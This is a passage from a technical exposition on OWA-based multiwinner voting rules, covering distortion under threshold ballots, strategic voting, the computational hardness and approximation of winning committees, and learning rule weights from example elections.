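Every non-increasing list of weights that starts with 1 satisfies these conditions, because it is a mixture of best-t lists. The median list (0, 1, 0) does not satisfy them, because the utilities (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have value 0 under it, while their sum, (1, 1, 0), has value 1.

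The deterministic rule replaces each utility with the lower end of its group, called its virtual utility, and applies the weights as usual. The thresholds are 1/δ, 1/δ² and so on down to 1/(2m), where $\delta=(2m)^{1/t}$. With 100 candidates and three thresholds, δ is about 5.85, and the thresholds are about 171, 29 and 5 points out of 1,000. If a voter's utilities for four candidates are 500, 100, 20 and 3 points, the rule counts them as 171, 29, 5 and 0. It never overstates a utility, and it understates those of at least 5 points by a factor of at most 5.85.

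The remaining risk is that the utilities counted as zero add up to a lot. Let L be the sum of the weights, which is 1 for first-only weights and k for constant weights. Each ignored utility is below 1/(2m), so ignoring them reduces the welfare counted for a committee by at most nL/(2m).

The best committee, S*, is worth at least nL/m. To see why, consider a committee drawn at random. On average, its members have k/m of each voter's total utility of 1. With non-increasing weights, a given total is worth least when it is spread evenly over the k members, and it is then multiplied by L/k. The expected benefit per voter is therefore at least L/m. Ignoring small utilities costs at most half of the best committee's welfare, whatever L is. If V is the welfare calculated from virtual utilities and S is the elected committee,

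$$W(S)\ge V(S)\ge V(S^*)\ge\frac{1}{\delta}\left(W(S^*)-\frac{nL}{2m}\right)\ge\frac{W(S^*)}{2\delta}.$$

The distortion is therefore at most $2(2m)^{1/t}$ for every committee size and every non-increasing list of weights. Concentrated weights make the ignored utilities less important, but they reduce the guaranteed welfare of the best committee in the same proportion. The weights still affect who wins, and the guarantee holds only if the designer counts the votes with the same weights that measure voters' benefit.

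The paper also gives a rule that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it elects the committee with the highest virtual welfare. On tails, it draws a committee at random. Because the random committee partly makes up for the ignored utilities, the last threshold can be higher, and the others can be closer together. With three thresholds and 100 candidates, they are about 316, 100 and 32 points. The distortion is at most

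$$2\min\left(m^{1/(t+1)},\,\frac{m}{k}\right).$$

For 100 candidates and five seats, the two guarantees are:

| Thresholds | Deterministic rule | Rule with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Under best-representative utility, two thresholds are therefore enough to guarantee a distortion of at most 28.3, while every deterministic ranked rule has a distortion of at least 284. Sorting 100 candidates into three groups also looks easier than ranking them all, although it requires voters to think about a scale.

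The paper's lower bounds show how much better other rules could be. Suppose there is one threshold, at 1/95 or below, and every voter approves the same six candidates. At least one of them loses, and that candidate might be worth 90/95 to every voter while the other five are worth 1/95 each. If the other five win, the best committee is 90 times as good under first-only weights and 18.8 times as good under constant weights. Raising the threshold above 1/95 is worse, because the voters might then approve nobody, and the winners could be worth almost nothing.

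For committees of a fixed size, these lower bounds match the guarantees up to a constant factor as the number of candidates grows, so no choice of thresholds can make the distortion grow more slowly than $m^{1/t}$ for deterministic rules or $m^{1/(t+1)}$ for lotteries. At realistic sizes the bounds can be uninformative. For example, with 100 candidates, five seats and three thresholds, the general deterministic bound shows only that the distortion is at least 1. Unlike the guarantees, the lower bounds depend on the weights, so it remains open whether a better rule exists for constant weights when committees are large. For best-representative utility, the paper proves matching bounds for lotteries at every committee size, and for deterministic rules when at least a fixed share of the candidates lose.

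### A different threshold for each voter

Bhaskar and colleagues draw a separate threshold for each voter uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the voter approves the candidates whose utility to her meets it. She therefore approves a candidate worth 0.3 to her with probability 0.3. A candidate's expected number of approvals equals his total utility, so with additive utility the rule elects the candidates with the most approvals.

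The same idea works for any weights. A voter approves at least j committee members exactly when her threshold is no higher than her j-th highest utility for a member. The probability of this is equal to that utility. If she contributes $w_1+\dots+w_j$ points when she approves exactly j members, as in Thiele's rules, her expected contribution equals her contribution under the cardinal rule. Approval ballots can therefore give an unbiased estimate of every committee's cardinal score, provided voters answer honestly and their thresholds are random.

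The estimate needs many voters to be reliable. With ten candidates, the guarantee that Bhaskar and colleagues prove for additive utility requires about 41 million voters to limit the loss to 10%. But their bound is very conservative. If a candidate is worth 0.1 to everyone, the standard error of his approval rate among 10,000 voters is only 0.003. Voters' dislike of the procedure may be a bigger obstacle. Someone who values ten candidates equally has a 90% chance of approving nobody and a 10% chance of approving everybody, and might reasonably feel that chance decided whether her ballot counted.

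### The case against numerical ballots

If voters report their true utilities, the cardinal rule has a distortion of 1 by definition. The case against numerical ballots is that voters may be unable or unwilling to report their true utilities.

One problem with numerical ballots is the effort they take. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that someone has to explain the scale to voters, who must then turn vague feelings about every candidate into numbers. Caragiannis and colleagues favour rankings partly because they demand less thought. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tests them on voters. The best evidence in these papers that people can fill in numerical ballots is a large set of joke ratings, similar to the one Boutilier and colleagues used. This is weak evidence about elections, because the raters were not electing anyone.

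Another problem is that one voter's numbers may not mean the same as another's. Distortion, which measures how much welfare rankings lose, also adds up utilities across voters, so anyone who rejects such comparisons has little reason to accept it. The size of the loss also depends on how utilities are scaled. For rules that choose by lottery from voters' rankings and give voters no reason to lie, Bhaskar and colleagues find that the best possible distortion grows like $\sqrt{m \log m}$ if every voter's utilities add up to 1, but at least as fast as $m^{2/3}$ if utilities only have to lie between 0 and 1. In the second case, some voters can have much more at stake than others, and rankings don't show which ones.

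The most serious problem is probably exaggeration. Normalising utilities stops a voter from gaining influence by multiplying all her numbers by 10, but she can still move points from one candidate to another. Suppose three voters each divide 10 points among three candidates, two seats are available and all members count equally. Their true utilities are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
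| Voters 2 and 3 (each) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone is honest, a gets 15 points, c gets 8 and b gets 7, so {a, c} wins and voter 1 gets a utility of 7. She can see that a will win a seat without her points, so she gives all 10 to b instead. The totals become 10 for a, 14 for b and 6 for c. Now {a, b} wins and her utility rises to 8, while total welfare falls from 23 to 22.

Voters 2 and 3 can reason in the same way and give all their points to c. If all three do this, a gets no points and {b, c} wins. Everyone's favourite has lost, each voter's utility is 5, and total welfare is 15.

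Rankings limit this kind of damage but don't prevent it. Under k-Borda, honest voters also elect {a, c}. If voter 1 moves b above a, b ties with c for the second seat, so she may still gain from lying. But if all three voters move their second choice above a, the totals are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, and {a, c} still wins. A voter who ranks another candidate first can still put a in second place, but a voter who gives all 10 points to another candidate has none left for a.

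Bhaskar and colleagues call a rule truthful if no voter can ever increase her expected utility by misreporting her preferences. They prove that with one seat and two candidates, every truthful rule ignores how strong preferences are, even if it uses a lottery. If strength affected the outcome, a voter with a mild preference would have a reason to claim a strong one. Numerical ballots are therefore of no use to a truthful rule in this case. The best such rule has a distortion of 1.5 and gives a candidate with 60% of the votes only a 57% chance of winning.

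Their ranked lottery for committees is truthful too. Half the time, it draws a committee at random. Otherwise, it picks a random voter and elects one candidate from her ranking, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and can fill the other seats at random. A voter's ranking matters only if the lottery picks her, and ranking a candidate higher can then only increase his chance. They prove that no truthful ranked rule can have a distortion that grows more slowly. In theory, requiring truthfulness therefore adds very little distortion, but few electorates would accept this rule. With 100 candidates, even when the lottery picks a voter, it chooses her favourite from her ranking only 19% of the time.

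With threshold ballots, voters can still gain by misreporting which candidates reach the threshold, as Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, and the guarantees for these ballots assume that voters report truthfully. Threshold ballots limit how finely voters can adjust their claims, but a guarantee of 11.7 with three thresholds is no reason to prefer them to rankings if voters fill them in strategically.

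### Worst cases and average losses

Distortion describes the worst possible election, and the average loss of welfare can be much smaller. Caragiannis and colleagues tested 11 deterministic ranked rules on elections with eight voters, ten candidates and one to four seats. The utilities were drawn at random, taken from the joke ratings, or drawn at random to fit real rankings of sushi and T-shirt designs. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting and again counted only each voter's utility for their favourite winner. Any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 11 at these sizes, but in the simulations the best committee was on average no more than about 1.25 times as good as the elected one.

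Regret is the difference in welfare per voter between the best committee and the elected one, so it doesn't depend on what counts as zero utility. In the four-voter example, electing {a, b} when voters 3 and 4 are keen loses 2 points, so the regret is 0.5. If at most half the candidates win, 0.5 is also the lowest worst-case regret that a deterministic rule can guarantee. In the simulations, average regret was generally below 0.1.

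Two of the tested rules choose the committee with the best worst-case guarantee for the rankings they receive, one by minimising distortion and the other by minimising regret. To the researchers' surprise, the regret rule did better on both measures, including the average ratio. Guarding against the worst ratio can evidently make a rule do considerably worse in ordinary elections. The regret rule also beat all nine standard rules in every case except single-winner elections with the joke ratings. Borda did well only for one seat, and choosing the candidates with the most first places did well only for larger committees.

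This comparison leaves out Chamberlin-Courant, the most relevant OWA rule. Borda uses constant weights, so, as expected, it does badly when only a voter's favourite member counts. In the first experiment, the researchers drew each voter's utilities uniformly from all lists that add up to 1. This is the same as drawing independent exponential utilities and dividing them by their total, so the expected utilities have the same proportions as for the exponential distribution. First-only weights with the exponential distribution's utility vector therefore maximise expected welfare, and no ranked rule can have lower average regret in that experiment.

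Benadè and colleagues used data from participatory budgeting elections in Boston in 2015 and 2016 to compare the average welfare that different types of ballot produce. Threshold approvals did better than rankings and the other ballots they studied, as they also did in the worst case. This is some evidence that asking about strength of preference also helps in ordinary elections, at least when voters benefit from every winning project and answer honestly.

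## Computing the winning committee

The obvious way to find the winner is to score every possible committee. The six-voter election has only 20 possible committees, but an election with 100 candidates and ten seats has about 17 trillion. For a fixed number of seats, this method takes polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the election. But that power grows with the number of seats, so the method soon becomes impractical as seats are added.

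With constant weights, the search is unnecessary, because the k candidates with the highest total utilities form a winning committee. SNTV is just as easy to compute, since its weights don't affect the result. Skowron and colleagues conjecture that, for general utilities, constant weights are the only natural family with a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Elections built from graphs

Skowron and colleagues prove that finding the winner is NP-hard for every family of weights that never increase and are not constant, even on approval ballots. A polynomial-time algorithm for such a rule would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method, and would prove that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but this is unproven.

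The proof turns a known NP-hard problem, vertex cover, into an election. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some pairs of them, called edges. The vertex cover problem is to decide whether some K vertices touch every edge, and it remains NP-hard when every vertex has exactly three edges. In the election, each vertex becomes a candidate, each edge becomes a voter who approves the two candidates at its ends, and there are K seats.

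Every candidate has three supporters, so every committee receives 3K approvals in total. Suppose there are n voters, and z of them approve nobody on the committee. The other n − z voters each contribute the first weight, and the remaining approvals earn the second weight. The score is

$$(n-z)w_1+(3K-n+z)w_2=nw_1+(3K-n)w_2-z(w_1-w_2).$$

If the first weight is larger than the second, each voter left out lowers the score by the difference. A committee therefore reaches $nw_1+(3K-n)w_2$ only if its members touch every edge, so an algorithm that finds the best committee can also solve vertex cover. With constant weights the difference is zero, so the score is the same whether or not anyone is left out.

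For example, take the candidates a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3, and nine voters who each approve a different pair of one a-candidate and one b-candidate. With three seats and harmonic weights, the target score is 9. The committee {a1, a2, a3} gives every voter one approved winner and scores 9, while {a1, a2, b1} leaves two voters without one and scores 8.

If the weights first drop after position p, the construction adds p − 1 candidates whom everyone approves, along with p − 1 more seats. These candidates take the first p − 1 weights, and the rest of the argument is the same.

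Another construction covers weights that are almost constant, such as (1, ..., 1, 0). It turns each edge into two voters, one who approves both of its ends and one who approves all the other candidates. If the committee contains at least one end of the edge, the two voters together contribute K points. If it contains neither, the first voter contributes nothing, and the second approves all K winners but contributes only K − 1 points because the last weight is zero. Changing the last weight from 1 to 0 therefore makes an easy problem NP-hard.

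In that case, however, only the last few percentage points of the best score are hard to achieve. Skowron and colleagues show that if the weights never increase, the committee that wins under constant weights always achieves at least a share of the best score equal to the average weight divided by the first weight. This share is 95% for 20 seats and the weights (1, ..., 1, 0), but only 29% for ten seats and harmonic weights.

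Finding the winning committee is still NP-hard with Borda points under Chamberlin-Courant and under the weights (1, ..., 1, 0). Skowron and colleagues left open whether it is also NP-hard under arithmetic and geometric weights.

### The greedy algorithm

When the weights never increase, there is a fast method that always gets reasonably close to the best score. The greedy algorithm starts with an empty committee and repeatedly adds the candidate who raises the score most. Its guarantee depends on submodularity, which the best-t lists established for each voter's benefit. The total score is a sum over voters, so it is submodular too. If S is contained in T and c belongs to neither, then

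$$\text{score}(S\cup\{c\})-\text{score}(S)\;\ge\;\text{score}(T\cup\{c\})-\text{score}(T).$$

Skowron and colleagues run the algorithm on an election with three voters, three seats and the weights (2, 1, 0). The table shows the voters' utilities, followed by the amount each candidate would add to the score at each step:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | a6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
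| Voter 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Gain at step 1 | **48** | 30 | 38 | 48 | 46 | 34 |
| Gain at step 2, after a1 | – | 15 | 21 | **28** | 27 | 21 |
| Gain at step 3, after a1 and a4 | – | 2 | 7 | – | **8** | 5 |

At the first step only the first weight applies, so a1 adds 2 × (10 + 6 + 8) = 48. Candidate a4 would add the same amount, and starting with a4 leads to the same committee. At the second step a4 adds 28, and at the third a5 adds 8. The result is {a1, a4, a5} with 84 points. This happens to be the highest possible score, which {a3, a4, a5} also reaches.

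The algorithm doesn't always find the winning committee. In the six-voter election with the same weights, it elects a1 first, and then a2 and a5 tie for the second seat. Choosing a2 leads to the winner, {a1, a2, a6}, with 77 points, while choosing a5 leads to {a1, a5, a6}, with 75.

There is a limit to how badly it can do. At any step, adding all the members of the best committee would close the gap between the current score and the best one. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most

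$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k\le\frac1e$$

of the best score. The algorithm therefore guarantees 70% of the best score with three seats and at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with any number.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the guarantee of 1 − 1/e (about 63%) for all non-increasing weights. On approval ballots, Chamberlin-Courant is the maximum coverage problem, in which each candidate's supporters form a set and one chooses k sets to cover as many voters as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that exceeding 1 − 1/e for this problem is NP-hard. Some weights, such as (1, ..., 1, 0), still allow better guarantees.

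An approximate answer seems acceptable for choosing films, particularly when the utilities are themselves estimates. In a political election, though, even a small shortfall could change who gets a seat, and a candidate who would have won under the official rule would have good reason to complain. Skowron and colleagues suggest treating the algorithm as a voting rule in its own right. With approval ballots and harmonic weights, this rule is Thiele's sequential version of proportional approval voting, which Sweden used briefly in the early twentieth century.

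### Why Borda points are easier to approximate

Chamberlin-Courant is much easier to approximate with Borda points than with approval ballots. Suppose there are 99 candidates and nine seats. The members of a randomly drawn committee divide a voter's ranking into ten parts of equal expected length, so her favourite member is in tenth place on average, which gives her 89 of the 98 available Borda points. If she approves only two candidates, a random committee has a 17% chance of containing at least one of them.

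In *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021) use this observation to analyse the Banzhaf algorithm, which fills the seats one at a time. At each step, it adds the candidate with the highest average score across all committees that contain that candidate and the members already chosen. This average never falls from one step to the next, so the final committee scores at least as much as a random one does on average. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/(k + 1) of the best score, or 90% with nine seats. They also show that the greedy algorithm guarantees 1 − 2/(k + 1), or 80%.

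Any accuracy below 100% is therefore possible in polynomial time. For example, one can guarantee 95% by using the Banzhaf algorithm when there are at least 19 seats and trying every committee when there are fewer. Trying every committee can still be impractical, because 100 candidates and 18 seats give about 3 × 10¹⁹ committees.

Skowron and colleagues had already proved more generally that, with Borda points, polynomial-time algorithms can come as close as desired to the best score for any weights that are zero after a fixed number of positions. The same is true of geometric weights, because the first few make up nearly all of the total. If each weight is half the one before, the first five make up about 97%.

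Approval ballots are hard when voters approve very few candidates. Suppose every voter approves 20 of 100 candidates, and 20 seats are available. At each step, some remaining candidate has the approval of at least a fifth of the voters who still lack an approved winner. Under Chamberlin-Courant, the greedy algorithm therefore reduces the number of these voters by at least a fifth each time, leaving at most 1.2% of all voters without an approved winner after 20 steps. If every voter approves only two candidates, the same argument guarantees only that at most about two thirds of voters are without one.

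### What a ratio measures

These percentages are not comparable between vectors, because adding a constant to every entry of the intrinsic utility vector changes the ratio between two scores without changing the winner. In the six-voter election under Chamberlin-Courant, the best committee scores 30 Borda points and {a3, a5, a6} scores 24. Adding 10 to every entry turns 24 out of 30 into 84 out of 90. The vector (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), which defines the same rule here, gives 12 out of 18.

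| Vector | {a3, a5, a6} | Best committee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 24 | 30 | 80% |
| (15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10) | 84 | 90 | 93% |

The committee's quality is the same in every row, so an algorithm with a 90% guarantee under one vector may be no better than one with a 63% guarantee under another.

Munagala and colleagues also measure dissatisfaction, the average place at which voters rank their favourite committee member, so lower is better. The best committee has an average place of 1, while {a3, a5, a6} has 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an average place within any constant factor of the lowest possible. With 99 candidates and nine seats, a committee can meet a guarantee of 90% of the Borda points and still give voters their tenth choice when another committee would give nearly everyone their first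 or second.

Munagala and colleagues also prove that the random committee's average place, (m + 1)/(k + 1), is essentially the best guarantee possible, assuming that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average. The greedy algorithm can do about 1.96 times as badly as this benchmark, but never more than twice as badly. Its advantage is that adding a seat never removes a winner. The Banzhaf algorithm lacks this property because it needs the number of seats from the start. No algorithm with the property can always meet the benchmark.

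### Weights that rise

If a later weight is larger than an earlier one, the gain from adding a candidate need not shrink as the committee grows, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee no longer applies. With the weights (0, 1, 0, ..., 0) and approval ballots, the algorithm has no basis for choosing the first candidate, because no single candidate adds anything to the score.

Skowron and colleagues give evidence that the difficulty goes beyond this algorithm. If the vertices of a graph are again the candidates and its edges the voters, but the first position has weight 0 and the second has weight 1, a voter contributes a point only if both ends of her edge win seats. The best committee is then the set of K vertices with the most edges among them, and finding it is the densest-k-subgraph problem. The best algorithm they cite can miss the optimum by a factor that grows roughly like the fourth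 root of the number of vertices, which is 10 for a graph with 10,000 vertices.

The weights (0, 1, ..., 1) are therefore probably very hard to approximate, while (1, ..., 1, 0) can be approximated as closely as desired. The difficulty of approximation also depends on the intrinsic utility vector. With Borda points, even (0, 1, 0, ..., 0) can be approximated to any accuracy, because a large committee has enough seats to give most voters two members they rank highly.

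Hurwicz weights (λ, 0, ..., 0, 1 − λ) rise at the end, but one can ignore the last weight and look for a good Chamberlin-Courant committee. For λ = 0.7, the greedy algorithm then guarantees 44% of the best Hurwicz score. However, this method ignores each voter's worst committee member, and taking that member into account was the reason for using Hurwicz weights.

In the extreme case of last-only weights, (0, ..., 0, 1), a voter with an approval ballot adds to the score only if she approves the whole committee. The task is then to choose k candidates so that as many voters as possible approve all of them. This is closely related to finding a large group of voters and candidates in which every voter approves every candidate. Skowron and colleagues conclude from work by Feige and Kogan that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best score, unless 3-SAT has an algorithm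 that takes only about $2^{n^{3/4}}$ steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them.

### Finding the exact winner with an integer program

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and many real elections are small or simple enough to solve exactly. The usual method is to write the problem as an integer program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear conditions on whole-number variables. General-purpose software can solve such programs, although it may take a very long time.

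Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, gives a program for rankings and non-increasing weights. A variable $y_c$ is 1 if candidate c wins a seat and 0 otherwise. Another variable, $x_{i,\ell,r}$, is 1 if voter i has at least ℓ committee members in her top r places. With $u_{m+1}=0$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad&\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{r} w_\ell\,(u_r-u_{r+1})\,x_{i,\ell,r}\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_c y_c=k,\\&\sum_{\ell}x_{i,\ell,r}\le\sum_{c\text{ in }i\text{'s top }r}y_c\quad\text{for every }i\text{ and }r.\end{aligned}$$

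(The paper's printed formulas reverse some of the indices.) A member in place r belongs to the voter's top r, top r + 1 and so on, so the gaps from that place downwards add up to $u_r$. If a voter has two members in her top r, the last condition allows two of her variables for that r to equal 1. Since the weights never increase, choosing the first two is optimal. With rising weights, the solver would wrongly use the larger, later weights first. Skowron and colleagues give a program that works for any weights because extra conditions force each voter's members into the right order.

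With 1,000 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats, either program has a million voter variables. With approval ballots, it needs only one variable per voter per seat, or 10,000 in total.

### Candidates on a line

Solvers usually begin with the relaxation, a much easier problem that allows fractions between 0 and 1. Its solution may not give a usable committee. Suppose six voters each approve a different pair of four candidates, two seats are available, and each voter's score depends only on their favourite committee member. Giving every candidate half a seat provides each voter with one approved seat in total, for a score of 6. Every two-member committee leaves one voter without an approved member and scores 5.

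Peters proves that this problem disappears if rankings are single-peaked. The candidates can then be placed on one line, such as a left-right spectrum, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Her top r candidates therefore form an unbroken stretch of the line. If the program's columns follow the order of the line, the ones among each condition's candidate entries are consecutive. Such a matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Adding the voter variables preserves this property, so the relaxation always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, which a solver can find in polynomial time.

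This covers every ordinal OWA rule with non-increasing weights. It also covers proportional approval voting when each voter approves an unbroken stretch of candidates, a case that Elkind and Lackner had conjectured to be NP-hard. The solver doesn't need the order of the candidates as input, or even a guarantee that one exists. If the rankings are not single-peaked, the program is still correct but may take longer.

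The same proof works for numerical ballots whose order of preference is single-peaked. The proof depends on the constraints, and the utilities appear only in the quantity to maximise, so each voter's own utility gaps can replace those of the common vector.

With last-only weights, the winning committee is easy to compute on single-peaked rankings for a different reason. A voter's least favourite member is always at the left or right end of the committee, so the members in between don't affect the score. With 100 candidates there are at most 4,950 pairs of ends to try, and if enough candidates lie between a pair, any of them can fill the remaining seats.

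### Few seats and little overlap

Another way to make the problem easier is to look for algorithms that are slow only when a particular number, called the parameter, is large. If the parameter is the number of seats, k, the goal is a running time of f(k) times a fixed power of the election's size. The function f may grow very fast, but k no longer appears in the exponent of the number of candidates. Gupta and colleagues note that the problem is W[2]-hard for this parameter, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely. For proportional approval voting, this is true even if each voter approves at most two candidates.

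They therefore add a parameter d, the smallest number such that no d voters all approve the same d candidates. Their algorithm comes within any chosen error ε of the best score for non-increasing weights on approval ballots, in time

$$\left(\frac{dk}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(d^2k)}$$

multiplied by a polynomial. If the score to reach is high, the algorithm keeps only the candidates with the highest individual scores and tries every committee among them. This works because the supporters of different candidates overlap little when d is small. If the score to reach is low, the algorithm searches for large groups in which every two candidates have the same supporters in common, and discards the weakest candidate from each group. Some other member of the group can always take that candidate's place.

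Gupta and colleagues suggest an example of an election with little overlap, in which 5,000 students elect ten representatives from 200 candidates. Even with d = 2 and an error of 10%, the high-score step would keep 810 candidates if every voter's first weight is 1, so it would not remove any of the 200. The result explains what makes the problem hard, but it doesn't yet give a practical method for elections of this size.

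They also give an algorithm that avoids approximation by allowing one extra seat. Its running time has the same general form, with k and d as parameters, and it finds a committee of k + 1 members that scores at least as much as the best committee of k. This could be useful for choosing films or journals, where the budget may cover one more item, but a parliament can't usually add a seat to simplify the computation. For proportional approval voting, they find an exact algorithm that is fast when the target score is small, which settles a question Yang and Wang had left open. The score is rarely small in a real election, though, because it is at least the number of voters who approve of at least one winner.

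### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness shows that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, but not how slow the best algorithm must be. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which 3-SAT with n variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a separate refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes

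$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The blog post also points out that a result derived from ETH may still be true, although it now needs another proof.

The results on OWA rules depend on several different assumptions:

| Result | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm for non-constant, non-increasing weights on approval ballots | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
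| No general guarantee above 1 − 1/e in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No better guarantee for the average place under Chamberlin-Courant | ZPP ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No exact algorithm in time f(k) multiplied by a polynomial | FPT ≠ W[2] | Unaffected |
| No guarantee above 1 − 1/e even in time $f(k)N^{o(k)}$, where N is the number of voters and candidates | Gap-ETH | Lost its support |
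| No fixed share of the best score for last-only weights | 3-SAT takes more than about $2^{n^{3/4}}$ steps | Assumption still stands |

The bound that lost its support, which Gupta and colleagues quote from Manurangsi, is that beating 63% takes almost as long as trying every committee. It depends on Gap-ETH, a stronger form of ETH that also rules out fast ways of telling satisfiable 3-SAT problems from those that are far from satisfiable. A fast exact algorithm for 3-SAT refutes both hypotheses.

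W[2]-hardness relies on a separate assumption about parameterised problems, FPT ≠ W[2], where FPT is the class of problems with algorithms of the ideal form described above. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies FPT ≠ W[2]. The refutation of ETH therefore removes one reason to believe these assumptions but doesn't contradict them. Molter uses FPT ≠ W[1] to recover many of the running-time bounds that had relied on ETH.

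The new algorithms don't contradict the assumption behind the last-only result, because they are only slightly faster than exponential. If we ignore constants and take n = $2^{64}$ variables, the new exponent is about three quarters of n, while $n^{3/4}$ is n divided by 65,536. (Skowron and colleagues state the condition for "some" exponent above 3/4, but it has to concern exponents close to 3/4, because trying every assignment already achieves exponents just above 1.) Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. In its equivalent form for 3-SAT, this hypothesis rules out algorithms that take $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed ε above zero. It is stronger than the last-only result needs, and the new algorithms don't contradict it either. Brunner and colleagues also use it to re-derive a limit on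 approximating densest-k-subgraph, the problem behind the weights (0, 1, 0, ..., 0).

The refutation makes no practical difference yet to computing a winning committee. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

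## Learning or designing the weights and the vector

Many more people could look at a set of ballots and pick the committee that should win than could say whether a voter's second representative should count half as much as her first. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, give the example of a website that lists a city's 20 best theatre performances every week. Visitors mark their favourites, and for the first ten weeks the site also pays experts to choose an ideal top 20. The site then looks for a rule that turns the visitors' ballots into the experts' lists, and uses that rule from the eleventh week on.

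### Inferring weights from winning committees

Each example pairs a profile with its winning committee, or with several committees if they tie. Xia describes every possible committee S by a list of k numbers. The number $\psi_1(S)$ adds up all voters' highest utilities for a member of S, $\psi_2(S)$ adds up their second-highest utilities, and so on. The score is then

$$\text{score}(S)=w_1\psi_1(S)+\dots+w_k\psi_k(S).$$

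In the six-voter election, {a1, a2, a6} has the list (28, 21, 3), so the weights (2, 1, 0) give it 56 + 21 = 77 points. The lists depend only on the ballots, so the score is linear in the unknown weights.

Suppose an expert says that {a1, a2, a6} should win this election. It must then score at least as much as each of the other 19 committees, which gives 19 linear inequalities. If the first weight is 1 and the weights never increase, only two of them matter:

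$$w_3\le 3w_2-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_3\le \tfrac13+\tfrac12 w_2.$$

The comparison with {a1, a5, a6} gives a constraint that rules out first-only weights, and the comparison with {a1, a2, a3} gives one that rules out constant weights. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic weights all satisfy both constraints, as does (2, 1, 0). One judgement therefore excludes the extremes but leaves 78% of the area when the possible values of $w_2$ and $w_3$ are plotted on a plane.

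### How many examples are enough

Xia uses a standard model from learning theory in which profiles are drawn at random from an unknown distribution and an unknown rule in the class determines the correct winners. The aim is to find a rule that, with high probability, gives the wrong winners on at most a small share ε of new profiles from the same distribution.

The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class of rules is, which the Natarajan dimension measures. This dimension is the largest number of profiles for which we can name two possible answers each, such that for every way of picking one of the two answers for each profile, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. Knowing a rule's answers for some of these profiles then doesn't help to predict its answers for the others.

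For example, take two elections with three seats, four candidates and the Borda vector. In election 1, three voters rank the candidates c, a, b, d and two rank them b, a, c, d. In election 2, three voters rank them c, d, a, b and one ranks them b, a, c, d. Each election also has ten more voters with the ranking c, d, a, b and ten with c, d, b, a, which is enough to secure seats for c and d under the weights below. Candidate a beats b to the remaining seat in election 1 if $3w_2>2w_1$, and in election 2 if $3w_3>w_1$. All four combinations are possible:

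| Weights | Third member in election 1 | Third member in election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7, 0.4) | a | a |
| (1, 0.7, 0.3) | a | b |
| (1, 0.6, 0.4) | b | a |
| (1, 0.6, 0.3) | b | b |

The Natarajan dimension for three seats is therefore at least 2. With k seats, the same construction gives one election for each weight after the first, so the dimension is at least k − 1.

Xia proves that the dimension can't exceed the number of parameters. The paper's summary table gives an upper bound of k − 1 for OWA rules, but the proposition behind it lists k parameters, and the appendix explains that one can't be removed in the usual way. The theorem therefore gives only k. The bound of k − 1 still holds if at least one weight is positive. Xia's proof turns each profile into a list of k numbers, and the answer depends on whether the weighted sum of that list is negative. Any k such lists and the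 list (1, ..., 1) are linearly dependent, because they are k + 1 vectors in k dimensions. When the weights have a positive sum, this dependence makes at least one combination of signs impossible. With a single seat, the dimension is 0 because every positive weight gives the same rule.

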